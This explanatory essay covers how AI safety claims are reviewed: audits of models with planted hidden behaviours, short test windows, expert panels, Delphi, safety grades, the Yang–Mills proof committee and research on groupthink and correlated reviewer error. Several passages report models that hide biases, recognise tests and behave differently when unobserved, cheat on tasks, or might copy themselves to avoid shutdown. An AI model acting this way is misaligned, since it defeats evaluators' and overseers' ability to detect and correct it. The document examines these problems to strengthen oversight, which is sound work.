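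An estimate from planted faults can still mislead, because the faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases, such as gender or racial bias. An AI auditor that could only question the models succeeded more often with those that openly used the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). A success rate measured on those models would be much too optimistic for a model whose written reasoning does not reveal its bias.

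A model may sometimes show hardly any of the behaviour a reviewer is testing for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models under rules fixed in advance. Each had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen 3 14B did. Only seven passed, and a new search method then worked on all of them, but these were the models whose planted behaviours showed most clearly.

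The screening used Qwen for comparison, so it probably covered AuditBench's smaller models and not the larger ones behind the 35.5 per cent figure. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked the larger models and found that all of them showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained original did. Even so, when a search misses a fault in such a benchmark, the weakness of the fault may be part of the reason.

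Detection rates also vary with what the searchers expect. In one AuditBench comparison, the agent read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. It then identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 searches, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified a planted behaviour about animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. An overall rate hides such differences, so reviewers who find no faults should report which faults their search was good at finding.

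### Short test windows and models that recognise tests

Evaluators who work with AI companies described more ordinary obstacles in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before its release, but it got four and reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and expected the problem to get worse.

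Four people working eight-hour days for four days would have 128 hours. The searchers in the sandbagging game had 160 hours in their first phase, with no other duties and methods prepared in advance, and they got four out of five models wrong.

More time would not solve evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In an open statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Independent testing offers little protection, because a model that recognises the developer's tests may also recognise an outsider's.

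One response is to study real use, where there is no test for the agent to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for misbehaviour in 8,600 transcripts of people working with coding agents. Like the record of public use that METR relied on for Opus 4.6, such transcripts come too late to inform a release, and they cover only the tasks those people set.

Test results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the work on validity and evaluation cards, said that nobody has learned to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A full system has more sources of variation than a single model, and several agents working together have even more.

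The tests are still useful despite both problems. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research non-profit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen saw "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals beyond the task, which fits METR's finding from the spring.

That is also a search that found nothing, and its value as evidence depends on whether it would have found such a goal if there were one. For the models of early 2026 it probably would have, because METR found them poor at stealth and caught them cheating in much less ambitious ways. As models get better at concealment, finding nothing will be weaker evidence that no such goal exists, unless the searches also improve.

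## Asking a panel of experts

Even good tests leave some questions to judgement, such as how likely METR was to notice an agent with a hidden goal. Supporters of expert panels want several specialists to answer these questions together, following a fixed procedure.

The best argument for expert panels is that no single reviewer knows enough. Whether a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus depends on virology, how beginners behave in a laboratory, how easily people get past the model's filters, and who would try. METR, for example, left one step of Anthropic's argument largely uninvestigated because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

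Individual errors also partly cancel. If the right answer is 40 per cent and two reviewers guess 30 and 60, they are wrong by 10 and 20 points, but their average is wrong by only 5. If five reviewers make unrelated errors of about the same size, the typical error of their average is less than half that of one reviewer. (The gain is much smaller when they all make the same mistake.)

A regulator who has to act on five conflicting reviews must first combine them, and usually knows less about the subject than any of the reviewers. A panel combines the experts' judgments before the regulator sees them.

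### Averaging, agreeing and mapping disagreement

People ask panels for three different things and often confuse them. Averaging combines separate judgements into one number without requiring anyone to change their mind. Reaching agreement means finding a statement that everyone will sign. Mapping disagreement means recording who believes what and which facts would change their minds. The contract reviewers in the opening example gained most from mapping their disagreement, which showed that the purchasing manager had a different claim in mind.

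An insurer setting a premium may need only the average of the experts' estimates. A regulator who expects a company to contest its decision would rather have a statement the experts have signed, and someone choosing the next experiment needs a map of where the experts disagree. Using one of these in place of another can mislead. If one expert puts a risk at 1 per cent and another puts it at 19 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, but reporting that "experts put the risk at 10 per cent" misrepresents what they think.

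### A worked example of the Delphi method

The Delphi method can serve all three aims. Experts privately write down their estimates and reasons, read everyone else's with the names removed, and then confirm or revise their own. An organiser sets the wording of the question and the stopping rule beforehand, then combines the estimates at the end and reports how far apart they still are.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that outsiders will break a new model's safeguards within 30 days of its release. The numbers are invented.

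| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 15% |
| Expert B | 10% | 25% |
| Expert C | 20% | 35% |
| Expert D | 30% | 40% |
| Expert E | 85% | 80% |
| Mean | 30% | 39% |
| Median (middle estimate) | 20% | 35% |
| Spread (highest minus lowest) | 80 points | 65 points |

Between rounds, the other four experts read E's reason, which is that outsiders broke both earlier versions within a week using a technique the developer's tests do not cover. All four raise their estimates. E gives a slightly lower estimate than before after reading C's point that the developer has since added a second filter.

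Organisers often prefer the median because one extreme answer cannot move it far. If E had said 99 per cent in the first round, the mean would have risen to 32.8 and the median would have stayed at 20. But the exchange of reasons helped more than either way of averaging. E gave an extreme answer because E knew something, and the first-round median did not reflect that.

If the organiser had sent round only the numbers, E might have dropped to 40 per cent to fit in, which would have narrowed the spread but left the panel worse informed. Experiments on social influence show that this is a real risk, so a narrower spread is not in itself a sign of success. An honest report of this exercise would give the median of 35 per cent, add that one expert stayed at 80 per cent, and explain why.

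Fixing the stopping rule in advance also matters, because otherwise the organiser can keep adding rounds until the panel gives a convenient answer.

### A shared report and a set of grades

The two best-known standing panels on AI safety work differently from Delphi and from each other. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. A writing team drafts the text from published research. Outside specialists comment on the drafts, as does an advisory panel whose members are nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

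Bengio and the independent writers are responsible for the text and have full discretion over its content. The governments that nominate panel members do not approve it line by line, though they do approve the summaries of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, that way. The writers make no policy recommendations.

The International AI Safety Reports record dissent mainly by describing it. The 2025 edition reports that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition again describes opinion as divided. Readers learn what the positions are, but not what share of the experts holds each one.

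The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces grades instead. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions. Five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

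The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, using fixed descriptions of what each grade required. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' numbers to get a company's score in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

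Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. Mistral came last with 0.33. The letter grades can make small differences in score look larger than they are. A company gets the highest letter grade whose minimum score it reaches, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and dropped from the C+ it got in the previous edition. It would have kept that grade if about three of the reviewers' grades for it, out of as many as 42, had been one step higher. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to depend on a few grades.

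The averaging also builds in value judgments without any discussion of them. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weigh indicators equally within each domain, an existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as an information sharing one. The information sharing indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. Some people would regard that endorsement as a political position, not a safety practice.

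The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure but hides their disagreements. A C average could come from four Cs or from two As and two Fs. The International AI Safety Report describes where experts disagree but doesn't judge individual companies. The grades would be more useful for choosing between suppliers, and the report for deciding which claims to distrust.

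Neither panel can replace a review of a particular claim. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume their official documents are truthful.

### The worried and the unworried

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design and carry out an inquiry together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, organised one on AI in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

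For eight weeks, the worried group and the sceptics read and discussed each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions about the nearer future whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

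The exercise did not bring the worried and sceptical groups to agreement, but it helped show where they disagreed. One of the most useful questions was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, although the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups. Over the next thousand years, both groups saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome from AI: 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast things would happen and how well people would respond in time.

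Both groups made their estimates before AI systems could do most of what they do today, so the estimates are out of date. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's account of the project, is still worth reading for the method. It is good evidence that experts can understand each other's arguments and still not change their minds, so a panel that fails to agree has not necessarily been careless.

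Later work has compared panels' forecasts with what happened. In 2022 the same institute had run a larger tournament in which specialists and skilled forecasters debated long-term risks and also answered some short-term questions, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median forecast was 2.3 per cent among the skilled forecasters and 8.6 per cent among the specialists. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so any average of the two groups would also have been a poor forecast.

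Another exchange, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), brought two computer scientists who expect slow change together with the writers of a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They still disagreed about the pace, but they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. People who cannot agree on a probability can sometimes agree on what to do, and a decision-maker may need only that agreement.

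### Five physicists and a million lines of code

Panels also review capability claims. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the strong nuclear force, among others, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Mathematicians wanted a proof that it has an exact definition, with no approximations. OpenAI's proof concerns existence. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) describes the full prize problem as proving that the theory exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", which roughly means that it predicts no massless particles.

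OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form a committee. Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, all specialists in mathematical or theoretical physics, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Jaffe had written the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem with the physicist Edward Witten.

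The model's argument came as 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and about a million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) says that if the code passes, the proof is "guaranteed to establish its statement". This is a better check of validity than any panel, and nobody has to read the proof.

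When a computer checks a proof, it checks the statement as written in the code, using the code's own definitions. If someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd", the computer will accept a valid proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers. A person has to check that the code states the intended theorem.

How much work this leaves depends on the problem. When Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of Claude, the standard Lean library already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the proof's statement matched it exactly, according to a Hong Kong news report (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Yang–Mills theory needed far more human judgement. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence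 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 3 November, describes how the five members checked whether the code's definitions were standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the prose.

Experts also need to check that a formal proof matches the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the theorem is probably correct. But the paper gives a different argument from the verified proof, so studying it would not have shown readers how that proof works.

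On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members wrote "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. They had relied on the computer to check the proof's validity and spent their own effort on its meaning, which was a sensible use of five experts.

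The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, as Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November. Checking the first version by computer would not have revealed this problem. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) argues that OpenAI's proof does not solve half the prize problem. He points out that the problem's official description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory, and he argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. His objection concerns how the theorem is described, not whether the proof is valid.

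Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the exclusion, seem to read it differently. Jaffe signed the committee's findings, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". That is good reason to accept the committee's reading. Still, Woit's question is the right one for a reviewer to ask, and a precise answer has to come from the properties that the committee's stronger tests cover, not from the members' reputations.

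The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem Lean cannot detect. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI had made its expert groups responsible for ensuring that earlier researchers got credit.

Who deserves credit for the proof also affects what it shows about the model. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle to Balaban's programme except its great complexity, and thought ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can complete an enormous, difficult piece of mathematics using an approach people had already developed, but weaker evidence that AI can find such an approach unaided. Witten knows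 of no similar groundwork for the mass gap.

The committee's approval also covers less than OpenAI announced, because it applies only to the result on pure Yang–Mills theory. The company had also claimed proofs about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and about a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, objects that this completion lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why particles have mass. When the committee released this further material on 25 November, it marked every item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of.

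### Whether panels agree only on the obvious

Critics of consensus say that a text many people must accept tends towards claims nobody disputes. Each member can strike out a sentence they dislike, and specific sentences are the most likely to be cut. The government institutes' guidance on evaluations may be an example, since it doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

In a better-documented case, the IPCC projected in 2007 that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the published research offered no agreed way to estimate it. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement can hide the uncertainties policymakers most need to know about. An AI panel could likewise hide a risk that is severe but hard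 to estimate.

Defenders of consensus reports reply that people who disagree can still agree on an accurate description of their disagreement. The IPCC did disclose what its range left out, but many readers remember a range and forget the caveat, so the disagreement has to be in the headline. Averaging experts' separate judgments also avoids the problem, because nobody needs a colleague's consent. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index called companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", which a hundred co-authors would probably not have agreed to say.

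The drift toward generalities also seems to depend on the question. The International AI Safety Report covers a whole field for readers in dozens of countries, which makes generalities hard to avoid. The five members of the Yang–Mills committee had only one theorem to consider. All five signed a statement that the company's first test was too weak and its credits inadequate, even though the company had chosen their chairman. A panel reviewing a safety claim is more likely to be that specific if it starts with one claim in agreed wording and publishes each member's estimate beside the joint text.

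## Do reviewers converge on the truth or on one another?

A verdict signed by five reviewers is better evidence than a verdict signed by one only if the five could have disagreed. The Yang–Mills committee had a computer-checked proof to work from, but a panel judging whether a model is safe has less conclusive evidence. Its members may agree because the evidence convinced each of them or because they convinced one another, and readers can't tell which from the signatures.

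### Janis's theory of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain why able people had approved disastrous American policies, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to want agreement more than a sound decision.

Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a close-knit group is under stress, is cut off from outside experts, has no methodical way of comparing options, and has a leader who pushes a favourite plan. The members then feel invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents and keep their own doubts quiet. They take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep awkward information away from the group. They end up considering few options and barely examining the risks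 of the one they like.

The remedies follow from the conditions. The leader withholds their own opinion and skips some meetings. Every member has a duty to criticise, and members take turns as devil's advocate. The organisation brings in outside experts and has several separate groups work on the same problem.

Groupthink theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. None supported the whole chain from conditions through symptoms to bad decisions. One problem is that the theory is vague about whether groupthink needs all the conditions, grows with each one, or depends on the particular mix. The last reading fits the evidence best, but it would fit almost any evidence. Turner and Pratkanis note the irony that textbooks repeat a theory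 about conformity as established fact. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

Some parts of groupthink theory have held up better than others. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and 11 laboratory experiments. Janis considered closeness among members the most important condition for groupthink, but experimenters who compared groups of friends with groups of strangers, or told members that their personalities matched, mostly found that closeness had no effect. In one experiment, members of the less close groups held back their doubts more. An analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between closeness and the quality of decisions.

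Leadership mattered more, as groups whose leaders pushed a solution generally proposed fewer alternatives and used less of the information they had. In *Testing the groupthink model*, Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser (2001) again found that such groups discussed fewer facts and showed more symptoms of groupthink. There is also some evidence that poor procedure contributes to groupthink. Esser describes an analysis of the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. The jury faced most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, and the analysts credited its methodical way of working.

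The case studies are weak evidence because the researchers knew how each case ended. Anyone who searches a disaster report for suppressed doubts will probably find some. Even Janis's model of good practice, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, is open to dispute. Clark McCauley argued that President Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that the response had to be military, which looks like groupthink, and only then considered carefully what form it should take.

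The experiments avoid hindsight, but their participants usually had little to lose by disagreeing, unlike colleagues who will work together again. For a review team, the danger of a leader announcing a verdict first is better documented than the danger of members liking one another.

### How false agreement arises

"Groupthink" covers several mechanisms that need different remedies. The most familiar is social pressure, where a reviewer has a doubt but keeps quiet to avoid a quarrel. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes this from informational influence, where people set aside their own view because they believe others know better. A secret ballot protects reviewers from social pressure, but it doesn't stop them from sincerely deferring to others' verdicts they have already seen.

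Deference can grow into an information cascade. Suppose 21 reviewers examine a model in turn. The model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer's private examination gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Each reviewer announces a verdict but not the evidence for it. If the first two both say "safe", the third should say "safe" even after finding signs of danger, because two examinations outweigh one. Every later reviewer is in the same position, so the 21 verdicts reflect the evidence of only two people.

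The first two reviewers are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 42 per cent they disagree, and the process in effect starts again with the next two. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in about 9 cases out of 58, or 16 per cent. If all 21 had voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would have been wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. The loss of accuracy in this example comes entirely from passing on verdicts without the evidence, not from timid or careless reviewers.

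Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer without any contact. If five people judge a model's knowledge of biology from the same benchmark, and its questions have leaked into the training data, all five will overestimate the model. Five people who learned the same mistaken rule from the same teacher will also share an error. Improving how reviewers discuss a claim can't remove an error they all held before the discussion began.

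### Discussing what everyone already knows

Open discussion has its own fault, which psychologists study with a puzzle called a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes one where three judges choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is clearly better. All three judges know A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. But each judge knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, with no overlap between judges. Each judge therefore sees more weaknesses than strengths in A and more strengths than weaknesses in B, and prefers B.

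A vote would be unanimous and wrong, and more sophisticated ways of combining opinions fail too. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example in which three people all know the same two facts against a suspect, and each knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Weighting their votes by confidence produces a guilty verdict, although together they know three facts in the suspect's favour and only two against. People can avoid this error only by sharing what they know.

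Groups seldom reach the best decision when the information favoring it is split among their members, an arrangement called a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the time on what everyone knew, without necessarily deciding better. Carelessness doesn't explain the failure, because in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* most groups chose the worse option even though their members had the same goals and were paid for good decisions.

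Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up 40 per cent of the time, and a fact known to three comes up 78 per cent of the time. People then repeat the shared facts, which can feel like further evidence.

In a safety review, everyone on the panel may have read the developer's summary, while only the virologist knows that a test protocol leaves out the hardest step and only the security specialist knows that attackers have already beaten a similar filter. If the meeting goes through the summary page by page, neither fact may come up.

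The problem is less severe when somebody can demonstrate the right answer. Jarrett (2009) describes an analysis of 72 studies, with 4,795 groups, in which groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of opinion. A reviewer who knows that somebody solved an Erdős problem in 1961 can end the discussion by showing the others the paper, but there is no comparable proof that a risk is 10 per cent and not 1 per cent.

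### When influence improves a group's estimate

One argument for never letting reviewers compare notes is that they may mislead one another. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on that side. The researchers asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Some students learned nothing about the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer.

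The students who saw other people's answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Lorenz and colleagues also describe a "range reduction effect", in which the truth ends up near or beyond the edge of the group's estimates. For example, if the right answer is 40 and the first estimates run from 10 to 50, a reader would correctly consider 40 possible. If the range then narrows to between 18 and 30, the reader would rule it out. The students also became more confident without good reason.

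Later accounts have exaggerated this result. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reports that the group moved further from the truth, which is a stronger claim than that it failed to improve.

Six years later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reported that social influence could make estimates more accurate. They asked 1,360 people, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and assigned them at random to one of three conditions. In a decentralised network, everyone saw the answers of the same number of others. In a centralised network, one person was connected to everybody. In the control groups, people revised their answers alone. Estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

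Influence helped because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less, so the others' answers moved towards theirs. In a centralised network, the group's answers moved towards those of whoever was at the centre. A committee with a dominant chair resembles a centralised network, an arrangement that the groupthink experiments also give reason to avoid.

Even this is not a general rule. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and Becker. They found that equal influence worked better when the first estimates formed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but giving one person extra influence worked better when most estimates were low and a few were enormously high.

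In an invented example, the right answer is 14 and five people guess 10, 12, 14, 15 and 199. Their average is 50 because one guess is far too high. A new result is then made from one guess chosen at random, which counts for a third, and the average, which counts for the rest. Four times out of five, the new result is between 36 and 39, which is still poor but closer to 14. If the guess of 199 is chosen, it is almost 100.

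These experiments used questions with a known numerical answer, and they are of limited use to a safety panel. An extreme estimate may be a blunder, like 199, or it may come from the one person who knows something, like Expert E in the Delphi example. The panel can't tell which from the distribution of estimates, so it has to ask for reasons.

### What discussion does to grant panels

Panels that award research grants are closer to safety panels, because their members judge long technical documents and have no answer to look up. In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and gave them the same applications. After discussion, the scores within each panel were closer together, but agreement between the panels did not rise and, if anything, fell.

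Each of the four panels seems to have settled on a view of its own. If discussion had been leading them towards the true merit of the applications, their views should have moved closer together. Someone who saw only one panel would have mistaken its agreement for reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European grant scheme, cites earlier work with a similar result, in which discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

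Grant panel discussions may have little practical effect. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line. Before discussion, reviewers often agree very little. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists correlations between individual reviewers of about 0.2 in several studies, although one study found 0.80.

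Reviewers agree more often about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weak applications 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for top-scoring ones. Some of this gap arises because the scale's "don't fund" range was much wider than its "fund" range. If the rest carries over to safety cases, a panel's agreement that an argument is unsound deserves more trust than its agreement that the argument is sound.

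Reviewers' backgrounds are poor predictors of who will agree with whom. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews written for four Norwegian funders. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the effects of background were small.

### How many reviewers a panel is really worth

Correlated error, the tendency of reviewers to be wrong about the same things, reduces the benefit of averaging their estimates, and a short formula gives the size of the loss. If n reviewers make errors of about the same size, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, the panel is worth this many independent reviewers:

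n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the variance, or average squared error, of one reviewer is s², the average of m independent reviewers has a variance of s²/m, and the average of n correlated reviewers has a variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

Six reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 6 divided by 3.5, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 can't be equivalent to more than two independent reviewers, however large it is.

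| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 reviewers | Worth of 6 | Worth of 20 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than 20 with a correlation of 0.5. An organiser with money for more reviewers should therefore look for people with different training and different evidence before looking for more people. (The same arithmetic applies to panels of AI models, whose errors may also be correlated.)

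Independence also matters when reviewers search for faults instead of estimating a number. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they search independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. If they all look in the same places, and so either all find the flaw or all miss it, that chance is 70 per cent.

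Estimating r is difficult because it measures the correlation between reviewers' errors, not their opinions, and so requires cases where somebody knows the right answer. Forecasts eventually provide such cases. Both the specialists and the skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought it unlikely that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, so both groups erred in the same direction, but one question is far too few to estimate a correlation. Planted faults would provide known answers sooner. Without such tests, any figure for r in a safety review is a guess, and the table is most useful as a warning against simply counting how many reviewers agree.

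### Which remedies have evidence behind them

There is fairly good evidence for having reviewers write down a private judgement before discussion, as part of a larger procedure. *Improving deliberation* (Collins) cites a review in which groups using the Delphi method beat a simple average of individual estimates in 12 of 14 studies. Private judgement alone would not have solved the problem of the two job candidates, because every judge privately preferred the wrong one. Reviewers also need to write down their evidence, and somebody has to read out the items that only one reviewer listed.

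A private record can also show when discussion has made a good reviewer's judgement worse. Collins describes an experiment in which groups of five students forecast sales at a campus shop. Some groups discussed who their best forecaster was and submitted that person's estimate. This reduced the error by 7.5 per cent relative to the plain average, while Delphi reduced it by 2.3 per cent and ordinary discussion by 0.8 per cent. But the chosen forecasters had shifted towards the group's average during the discussion, and their final estimates were worse than their first ones. The experiment was small and covered one kind of forecast, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

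Devil's advocates have a mixed record. Waddell's *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that teams with a devil's advocate chose the best solution to a hidden profile but also had more personal conflict, which might make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the relevant facts are better hidden. Colleagues may also discount objections from someone they know is playing a part. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this directly in 2001 and found that a sincere dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of three versions of a devil's advocate.

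Sincere disagreement helps even when the dissenter is mistaken. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when all of those preferences were wrong, and better still when one member already favoured the right candidate. An organiser can apply this result with little effort by collecting first verdicts in private and then forming a panel of people who disagree.

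Some evidence also supports making group members accountable for their decisions. Esser describes a 1991 experiment in which people who expected to answer for a decision found it harder to agree, but shared influence more equally and made better decisions. In a follow-up, similar benefits appeared in groups of men but not in groups of women. Publishing each reviewer's estimate would make reviewers accountable in this way, but it would also expose them to the outside pressure that the AI Safety Index avoids by keeping grades confidential.

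The theoretical case for rival teams is stronger than the evidence for them. Collins finds some support in mock trials and war games for red teams, whose job is to attack a plan, but little general evidence that they improve a group's decisions. A rival team chosen for its opinions provides an opposing view but not an independent check. In 1976, for example, the CIA gave its intelligence on the Soviet Union to an outside group known as Team B, whose members already saw Soviet intentions as more threatening than the agency did. They produced a much more alarming assessment, and several of its claims later turned out to be exaggerated.

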